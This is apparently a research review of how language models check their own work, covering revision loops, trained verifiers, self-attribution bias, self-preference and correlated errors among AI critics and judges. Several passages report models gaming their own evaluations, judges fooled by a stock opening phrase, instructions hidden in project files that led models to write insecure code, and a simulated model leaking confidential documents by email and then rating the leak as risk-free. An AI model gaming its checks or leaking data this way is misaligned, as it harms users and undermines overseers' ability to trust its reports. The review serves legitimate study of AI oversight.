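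Some of this gain came from extra thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used its whole allowance on the first attempt, so a second step let it continue unfinished work. But Huang and Yang also required a proof to pass five checks before the process stopped. If a check misses a certain error 30% of the time, and the checks are independent, the error gets through all five only 0.2% of the time. But if each check also has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound proof, that proof passes all five only 59% of the time.

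Training can make a model's checking more honest. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They set out to change how training rewarded the model for calling flawed proofs correct.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score was to theirs. But it could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right low score and inventing faults to justify it. They therefore trained a second checker, also on experts' scores, to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. When they added the checker's judgment to the verifier's reward, the checker's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from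 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier scored proofs as accurately as before.

The proof-writing model then received 76% of its reward for the proof and 24% for its own assessment of it. If it wrote a worthless proof and accurately described the faults, it earned 0.24, but if it rated the same proof perfect, it earned nothing. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earned the full reward of 1, so the model's best strategy was to find and fix the faults before finishing.

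In the final system, one model wrote the proofs and checked them, and the proofs improved with more rounds of revision. With a great deal of computation, it solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded the results. This is strong evidence that a model can learn to criticize its own work in a field with clear standards. People set those standards, although automated labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training.

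Researchers have since applied the approach to research-level mathematics. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, a system in which versions of Google's Gemini Deep Think write, verify and revise proofs. Harder problems also reveal the limits of critics. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), an agent worked on open mathematical problems, and its critic stopped most wrong proofs. But at every stage the critic rejected one proof that human referees later judged correct apart from minor revisions. It also accepted a proof that relied on a claim the proof's references didn't establish.

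### Verdicts from outside the model

If a model stops revising once its answer passes a reliable check by a program, it won't replace a right answer with a wrong one, and further attempts can only help. This is why revision worked in the experiments with answer keys. Those experiments were unrealistic because nobody needs a model to answer a question whose answer they already have, but a test or proof checker can serve the same purpose without an answer key.

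Proof checkers come closest to a perfect verdict. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. The program rejects any invalid step, however convincing it looks or however confident the model is. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they wanted to prove, because Lean only checks whether the proof is valid for the statement it was given.

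Software tests are less complete, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A coding agent that assumes every timestamp is in UTC may write tests with the same assumption, and its invoice patch will pass them even if the assumption is wrong. Search can supply a fact that the model lacks, but the model still has to decide which sources are relevant and what they imply. Access to tools does not guarantee improvement either. In CorrectBench, a tool-using method called CRITIC lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points.

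Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when success depends on something the agent can't see. An agent repeatedly changed a product, and simulated users, whom it had no access to, determined whether each change had helped. The agent described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the result was no better or was worse. When the agent used its own judgment to decide which changes to keep, it kept all of them, and the product ended up 19% below the best version it had reached.

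A more demanding judge, which read the full product, every change and its own past verdicts, did not fix this. Of the changes it accepted, 44% made the product worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Verdicts based on the simulated users led to better results, even when the agent learned only whether each change had passed, not its score. On another task, the judge could see from the work itself whether the requirements were met, and it stopped accepting failures. This was a small pilot with one agent, but like the SAT results, it suggests that a model can check its work well when it can see the relevant evidence.

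Developers of automated research systems seem to have reached the same conclusion. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found only nine systems that complete the whole discovery cycle, and seven of them rely on a mechanical check or on running code.

### When a model's own score becomes the goal

Without an outside check, repeated revision can raise the score a model gives its own work more than it improves the work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate sentences, score the translations, and revise them for ten rounds, keeping a revision only if it received a higher score. GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher scores, while an independent measure of quality hardly changed.

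In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. Its first translation said that rats were developing diabetes. A human rater and GPT-4 both scored it −11, on a scale where 0 is perfect. After two revisions, the translation still said that rats were developing diabetes, and the human rater again scored it −11, but GPT-4 scored it 0.

Part of this effect would occur even if the model had no preference for its own writing. Its scores contain random errors, so keeping only the higher-scoring revisions favors those the model has overrated. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that much of what researchers had measured as self-preference was uncertainty about difficult cases, though some preference remained. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback reduced the bias. They also found that the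 revisions read more fluently, which may make the remaining errors harder for a person to notice.

Training on a model's own verdicts carries a greater risk, because it changes the model instead of a single answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for giving its most common answer. At first it improved about as quickly as a model trained on the true answers, since its most common answer was usually right. But because the reward was for consistency, with further training a model can earn it by confidently repeating a wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that this kind of reward helped only models already specialized in mathematics. It also found that rewarding models for certainty caused their performance to collapse in every setting.

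A model that judges its own answers can also learn what the judge will accept. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a single symbol or a stock opening phrase could lead Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, though OpenAI's o1 did so only 6% of the time. *RLSR* (2025) found that self-judgment could work for Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Although Countdown answers are easy to check, the result depended on a carefully worded judging prompt. With weaker prompts, the model's reward diverged from its actual success.

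Very little outside information may be enough to keep a model from learning to exploit its own evaluations. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations became more accurate for a while. Then its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Including the true answer in the evaluation of 1% of the training problems prevented this drop in accuracy.

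## Leniency towards one's own work

A reviewer can miss a fault because it lacks the knowledge to detect it, or because it is more lenient towards work it identifies as its own. The first problem requires a reviewer with different knowledge, but leniency might disappear if the reviewer identified the work as someone else's. Researchers can distinguish the two causes by keeping the work the same and changing only its apparent author.

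### People who rejected their own arguments

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave 237 online participants five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to choose an answer and explain why. The participants then saw each problem again, with their own earlier answer and what they believed was another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their answer.

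On one of the five problems, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and explanation as another participant's, and attributed a different answer to the participant. This substitute was the right answer for participants who had answered wrongly, and the most common wrong answer for those who had answered correctly.

The participants who didn't notice the switch rejected their own argument in 56% of cases. This group rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% for right ones. The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

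A second experiment, with 174 people, tested how critical people are of an argument while writing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Writing the justification led them to change 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the same arguments were later presented as someone else's, participants who didn't notice they were their own rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. They could tell good arguments from bad to some extent, but hadn't done so while writing them.

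About half the participants (53% in the first experiment and 46% in the second) noticed the switch, or said they had when the researchers described it, and the main results exclude them. In the first experiment, people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice, so most of those who remained had been wrong. This affects the gain in accuracy, because one of the two answers was always right and choosing between them at random would have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. If a group that was right 80% of the time rejected its own arguments at the same rates, the revision formula from the previous section implies that its accuracy would fall to about 60%.

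Participants who read their own argument under another name also believed that they had given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument they were judging. Trouche and colleagues point out that people examine arguments they disagree with more carefully, whoever wrote them. A model that reviews its patch in a fresh context doesn't remember writing it, but it also has no opposing answer to defend, so it may not become as critical as these participants did.

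### The same error in two places

An experimenter can change the apparent author of a text and nothing else when testing a chat model, because the model reads a conversation as turns labelled as the user's or its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake, such as "the answer is 3" for 1 + 1, either in the user's turn or in the model's turn, as if the model had just written it, and then let the model continue. If the model corrects the mistake in the user's turn but not in its own, lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

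Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends up with the right answer. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's turn and 42.7% of those in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. A model that treated both alike would score zero, and one that corrected only the user's errors would score 100%.

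The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The table gives the models' average accuracy. The errors in the first two columns are artificial, while those in the last come from solutions that a language model wrote.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | Grade-school math | Harder math |
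|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's turn | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers train chat models on examples of good answers, and the people who write or choose those examples prefer polished ones without false starts. In several widely used datasets, the typical example contains no words that could signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in the first and 170 in the second. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from the first dataset, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of the test questions were mathematical but nearly all of the training examples were not, so the model had apparently learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better arithmetic.

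Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in these tests, so the 64.5% average doesn't describe them. The average also measures how models treat planted errors under controlled conditions, and Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models overlook their own mistakes in actual use.

### Correcting an error without mentioning it

A model can recover from a mistake without mentioning it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how often models explicitly called a false claim wrong. They planted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other conditions, they showed it the same claim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in a stored memory.

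In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, presenting the claim as outside material raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points. On math problems, for example, Qwen2.5-72B called the claim wrong 17% of the time when it appeared only in the model's reasoning and 70% when it also appeared as a memory. Repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning added only 7 points, so repetition doesn't explain the increase. Setting the claim apart with brackets or neutral tags that named no source raised the rate to 33–40%. Part of the benefit therefore came from singling the claim out, and the rest from labeling it as outside material.

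Telling the model to distrust itself did not work. A warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered the rate to 3%, and a warning about its arithmetic lowered it to zero. Asking the model to restate and verify each intermediate result raised the rate only to 23%.

Yet the models' final answers hardly improved when the label changed. The models had often already recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The label may therefore matter less for an agent that only revises its work than for an engineer who reads the review to learn what was wrong. Chen and colleagues used only 30 problems for each combination, and chose problems on which the model had at first not corrected the planted error, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. In a smaller test, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error wherever it appeared.

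### Errors the models made themselves

These experiments use planted errors because the comparison requires a mistake the model can recognize. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected. When each model was shown its own errors in the user's turn, as if someone else had made them, it reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

This greatly limits what changing the label can achieve. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65% of the planted grade-school errors when they appeared in the user's turn, but from only 10% of its own errors in one collection of math problems and 4% in another. The problems were not equally hard, and leaving out the two most difficult sources raised the range for the first collection from 6–10% to 10–13%. But the difference in difficulty is also part of the finding, since a model makes most of its mistakes on problems it finds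 hard, where it is also least able to judge a solution.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch, because a model that fails to correct an error in the user's turn may still have the knowledge to do so. The figures come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and a stronger model might correct more of its own errors.

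*RiddleBench* (2025) made a similar comparison with a reasoning model, QwQ 32B. The model flagged flaws in its own reasoning 17.3% of the time and flaws in another model's reasoning 44.1% of the time. The paper suggests a "powerful self-confirmation bias", but the two sets of reasoning contained different flaws. QwQ may have accepted its own flawed reasoning because it still held the belief that led to the flaws, and it might have done so whoever the reasoning was attributed to. Tsui's test would settle this by showing the model its own flawed reasoning as if it were someone else's.

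### Ratings of finished patches

Coding agents often have to judge a complete piece of work rather than a single step. Khullar and colleagues tested 10 models on such tasks, including fixing real bugs in open-source software and deciding whether an action on a computer was safe. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model itself took it. For the baseline, the model rated the work in a fresh context, with the work in the user's turn.

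In the bug-fixing task, the models rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the projects' own tests established which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

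| Judge and setting, for patches written by GPT-5 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5, asked in a later turn of the same conversation | 0.92 |
| GPT-5, in the same turn as the patch | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the patch presented as its own | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, GPT-5 ranked a broken patch above a working one in about 1 pair in 100. When it wrote and rated the patch in a single turn, it did so in about 11 in 100. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, so a developer could not undo the effect by requiring a higher score before merging. That would have worked if every rating had risen by the same amount.

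The bias also affected judgments about safety. In one experiment, the researchers hid instructions in a project's files that led models to write insecure code. A model was then five times as likely to approve its insecure patch when the conversation implied that it had written the patch. In a simulation where models could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after leaking the documents itself. Shifts in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common.

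Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when it rated insecure code. More reasoning had no consistent effect, and the bias persisted. Tsui found that reasoning models have almost no blind spot, but those models were still working on a problem when they met the error, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was grading code it had finished. Training a model to catch slips as it works may therefore do little to make it a stricter judge of its finished work.

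The last row of the table shows how a developer could overlook all this. Claude Sonnet 4 lost no accuracy on patches that GPT-5 had written, even when the conversation presented them as Claude's. Developers commonly test an automated reviewer by having it grade a fixed set of patches, usually written by others. Such a test would make same-conversation review look nearly perfect, and the weakness would appear only once the model began to review its own work.

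The size of the effect in long projects is uncertain. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, whereas agents now do much of their work in sessions with many turns. The researchers also picked bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix. The bias was smaller and less consistent when models answered multiple-choice questions or rated essays that they had not written.

### Self-preference

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own output over other authors' output, differs from self-attribution bias. Tests for self-preference compare how a judge treats different pieces of work, so the judge may favor its own because it prefers the style or because the work is better. Self-attribution bias concerns a single piece of work that the same judge rates twice. The distinction matters for self-critique because a preference for a certain style comes from the model's weights and would persist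 in a fresh context.

Research on self-preference became prominent with a 2024 study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues, but much of the early evidence is weaker than it looked. A judge that can't solve a problem may back its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout backed its own wrong answers about 35% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more than it backed other models' wrong answers. Across the earlier experiments that the paper repeats, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

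Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own selections higher scores on average, but mostly because some models chose better. Kimi K2.6 favored its own selections by the widest margin, and nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

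This suggests that a model reviewing work without any sign of who produced it is less partial to its own than the early studies implied. It could still favor its own essays or code, where its style is visible.

### Labels and positions

Telling a model outright who wrote something has a modest effect on the score it gives. Khullar and colleagues gave models a patch in a fresh context and told them that they had written it, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. Average scores typically differed by no more than about half a point out of 10. The patch's position in the conversation caused the large shifts.

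Chae and colleagues emphasize labels more. They took selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges showed a difference in this direction. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's.

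The two findings are close relative to their scales. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 covers about 7% of the range, and half a point out of 10 covers about 5%. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the effect of labels fell to 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The judges even rated proposals labeled as their own slightly less feasible.

A label can matter more when it contradicts the position. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials its first answer was still visible, and in others it was hidden.

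Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from a different model, the gap disappeared, with changes in 33% of trials when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden, so merely seeing an answer doesn't explain the gap. Changing an answer less often isn't necessarily a mistake, but Gemma's confidence shows a bias. In trials without advice, its confidence was about right when the first answer was hidden but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was visible, even though seeing it provided no new information.

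Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 75% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 56%. Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as this kind of calculation warrants when its first answer was hidden, and about twice as far when the answer was visible. A model can therefore be both too lenient towards its own work and too ready to give in to a critic. If a developer has a fresh session write objections and returns them to the session that wrote the patch, that session may accept false alarms along with real faults.

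### What a fresh context can repair

A fresh context removes the cue that had the largest effect on ratings, since the critic receives the work in the user's turn. It requires no second model or retraining. It also seems to work better than repeating the review in the original session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found when it compared the two. Song extends this comparison to critics from other companies.

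The developer still has to be careful about what else goes into the new session. Calling the patch the critic's own work could bring back a little of the leniency, and an assurance that the work is sound could do more harm. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim from a stored memory only about 3% of the time. Adding a one-sentence instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate to 70%. Telling the invoice patch's critic in a handover note that the author has already confirmed the time zones might have a similar effect. The developer can avoid this by leaving the author's conclusions out of the session.

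Starting a new session doesn't correct a false belief that comes from the model's weights. If Tsui's range for small models held for a coding agent with 100 mistakes in its patches, a fresh session would correct between 4 and 11 of them. The number could be much higher for a leading model, but it depends on how many of the mistakes were slips the agent could recognize rather than results of something it didn't know.

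## Errors that author and critic share

An impartial critic can still approve a wrong answer because it believes the answer is right. In one of Zietsman's experiments, four AI coding tools reviewed five short functions, each with a planted bug that broke an industry rule. The tools had no specification stating the rules. One function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and the bug swapped the requirements, which are 30 minutes for jets and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated the swapped times as the official rule and declared the function correct. The prompt was neutral, so leniency towards its own work is an unlikely explanation. Google's Gemini caught the swap every time, but all four tools missed a violation of the medical coding rule that the code for an injury's external cause can't be the main diagnosis.

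### What a shared mistake costs

The share of outputs that are still wrong after a review is the product of two probabilities:

errors left = P(author errs) × P(critic misses the error, given that the author erred)

Suppose 100 of an author's outputs are wrong. A critic that misses 10% of those errors leaves 10 uncaught. A critic that shares the author's mistake in 60 of the 100 cases leaves at least 60, however carefully it reads, and 64 if it also misses 10% of the other 40. The critic's miss rate has to be measured on this author's errors, because a critic that misses only 10% of errors in general might miss far more of the ones this author tends to make.

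*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) calls the second probability "conditional error coupling" and examines how it affects the value of an approval. Suppose the critic approves all 900 right outputs. If it also approves 10 wrong ones, an approved output is right 98.9% of the time. If it approves 60 wrong ones, that falls to 93.8%, not much higher than the 90% before any review.

Repeating the review can make this worse by creating false confidence. If the same 60 wrong outputs pass every time, an output with five approvals still has a 93.8% chance of being right. Someone who treats the five approvals as independent would calculate that only 8% of wrong outputs pass all five reviews, and would put that chance at 99%. This argument assumes that the critic has no outside evidence, such as a test result, that could contradict the shared belief.

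### Adding a second critic

A second critic helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each of two critics misses a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The probability that both miss an error is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

The first term is the share of errors that two independent critics would both miss, and the second is the additional share that both miss because they are similar. If m is 0.4, both critics miss 16% of errors when ρ is 0, 28% when ρ is 0.5, and 40% when ρ is 1, in which case the second critic adds nothing.

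Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how strongly errors correlate when models answer questions. Among six models of similar accuracy, the correlation was 0.80 between separate answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models. If critics' misses had the same correlations and each review missed 40% of errors, 35% of errors would get past two reviews by one model, and 26% would get past reviews by two different models.

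Correlations between pairs of critics don't determine how often every critic in a larger panel misses the same error. Suppose there are four errors, A to D, and each of three critics misses two of them. If the first misses A and B, the second A and C, and the third A and D, then all three miss A. If the third misses B and C instead, at least one critic catches every error. In both cases each pair shares exactly one miss, so the correlation between any two critics is zero.

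Real models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen gave math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. Of the 330 problems that every model attempted, all 67 failed on 17 (5.2%), while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the exact ratio between the observed and predicted rates is uncertain, and a wrong answer key would also look like an error shared by every model.

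### How researchers measure overlap

Simple agreement between two models is a poor measure of shared errors because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 for comparing image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

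error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about 10 questions. Suppose they are both wrong on 55 instead. Then they are both right on 855, so they are either both right or both wrong on 910, or 91%. Independent errors would make that figure 82%, so their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. When two models are equally accurate, as these are, error consistency equals the correlation ρ between their errors.

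Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which uses the same formula but counts only matching answers. Suppose the two models chose the same wrong option on 33 of the 55 questions both got wrong. Their answers then match on 888 questions. Independent models with the same accuracy would match on 81.3%, because two wrong answers agree by chance a third of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3). CAPA is (0.888 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.40. CAPA can also use the probability each model gives to every option, which distinguishes a confident choice from a near tie.

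### Judges and the models they resemble

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favor models that make similar mistakes. Nine judge models marked other models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Yet Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, marked 67% of the Llama model's written answers as correct and 71% of those from Qwen2.5-7B, its smaller relative.

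All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. The remaining correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the other model marks that model's wrong answer as right. But the experiment doesn't establish the cause. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and the researchers know of no good way to do so.

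*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used each judge model's own multiple-choice answers as the answer key, which removed style from the comparison. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as right. It also underestimated stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

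Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture and models that were more accurate. On the first leaderboard, when two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 13 percentage points more often.

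The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a critic's miss rate. In the 1,000-question example, the models also gave the same wrong answer on 60% of their shared errors (33 of 55), but those 33 were only 33% of the first model's 100 errors. On another 22, the second model gave a different wrong answer, and that disagreement could still have alerted someone. Even 33% is only a starting estimate of the miss rate, since a critic that reads the author's reasoning may be persuaded by it or may notice the flaw.

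### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions produced only slightly more overlap, so the difficulty of the questions that strong models still get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend.

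*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models that had to pick the better of two responses. The last two columns are calculated from the others with the formula for two critics, as if every judge had its group's average accuracy.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 choices | Second judge wrong when the first is |
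|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 160 | 47% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 64 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 48 | 60% |

The strongest judges have the highest correlation but the fewest shared errors, so convergence doesn't mean that a system with better models lets more errors through. Better models make fewer errors, but a second model catches a smaller fraction of them, so adding one helps less than its accuracy suggests.

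Wrong labels could account for part of the correlation among strong judges. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges that got all of those cases right would be marked wrong on the same cases. Three such judges with 92% measured accuracy would have a correlation of about 0.36 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect, but they tested this on the weaker judges, which make so many real errors that a few wrong labels barely change the correlation.

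The lowest correlation, 0.07, was between strong and weak judges. Low correlation is useful only in a critic that is accurate enough for its objections to be worth checking, and a weak judge is often wrong for reasons of its own. Suppose a frontier judge that is right 89% of the time makes 1,000 choices, and an open model that is right 66% of the time checks them. With a correlation of 0.07, the open model would disagree with about 62 of the 110 wrong choices and about 292 of the 890 right ones.

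Choosing a critic from a different developer doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ from the author's. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40). Among the open models, those in the same family were more correlated on one dataset but not on another. Chen found slightly higher correlations within families than across them, 0.53 versus 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.40 versus 0.38 on a harder one.

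*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the choice of critic. Some models propose quotations for or against a claim. An auditor model then judges what each quotation shows, without being told which side the quotation is meant to support. In an early version, one small Qwen model filled every role. This version gave 22 wrong verdicts, all on claims the model also got wrong when judging alone.

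The researchers then used a larger Qwen model to propose quotations and compared auditors. Among claims that this model got wrong when judging alone, the system's verdicts were wrong in 24 of 52 cases when the same model was also the auditor, and in 32 of 59 when Google's Gemma was. This difference could easily be chance. As judges, the large Qwen model and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, compared with 0.52 for the large and small Qwen models. However, much of what the two larger models shared was a tendency to answer "not enough information" where human fact-checkers had reached a verdict. The prompt, which the researchers had developed with the small model, may have encouraged this.

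The overlap in models' errors also looks smaller after adjusting for tempting wrong options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and used the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, overlap averaged about 0.14. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by checking how well a compression program could shrink their responses together. Error overlap was 0.17 for the fifth of pairs with the most similar writing and 0.09 for the fifth with the least similar. A developer might therefore learn more about a potential critic from samples of its output than from knowing which company made it.

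### From multiple-choice answers to written criticism

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice tests, whereas a critic of a patch or an essay has no list of possible faults to choose from. The format can make models look more alike than they are, because the test supplies tempting wrong answers. In *ADAGE* (2026), a multilingual reasoning test based on proverbs, models that were wrong tended to choose the same option even in Amharic, where they did little better than guessing. Two models can also match because both favor the same letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, as would be expected if the questions depended on the same knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain letters, which came mainly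 from one small Llama model.

Multiple choice can also hide shared failures, since a model that doesn't know the answer may guess it correctly. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them there were 10 questions that every model got wrong.

Models' errors also overlap when they aren't choosing from a list of answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. However, the human figures come from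 other research, and an event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction.

A model's errors also persist when the details of a task change. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on mortgage applications, with two sets of documents for each question. Depending on the model, a wrong answer on the second set was 3 to 10.7 times as likely after a wrong answer on the first as after a right one. The paper attributes most of the errors to false beliefs, though some questions may have been harder than others.

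None of these tasks involves reviewing another model's work, but two studies connect overlap to reviewing. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured shared errors among 18 models on biology and psychology questions, giving more weight to failures on easy questions, which are harder to explain by chance. Three judge models then assessed answers to other questions. The more errors a judge shared with a model, the more often its approvals of that model's answers were mistaken. The correlation was 0.51 for law and business questions and 0.44 for math problems without answer options. Ordinary error correlation did not predict mistaken approvals in either case.

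*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests critique more directly, because its verifiers read complete solutions. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the author's, the more often it accepted the author's wrong solutions. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from being checked by a model from another family. These results support using a verifier from another family more strongly than the correlations between test answers do, although similar solutions may reflect shared style as well as shared errors.

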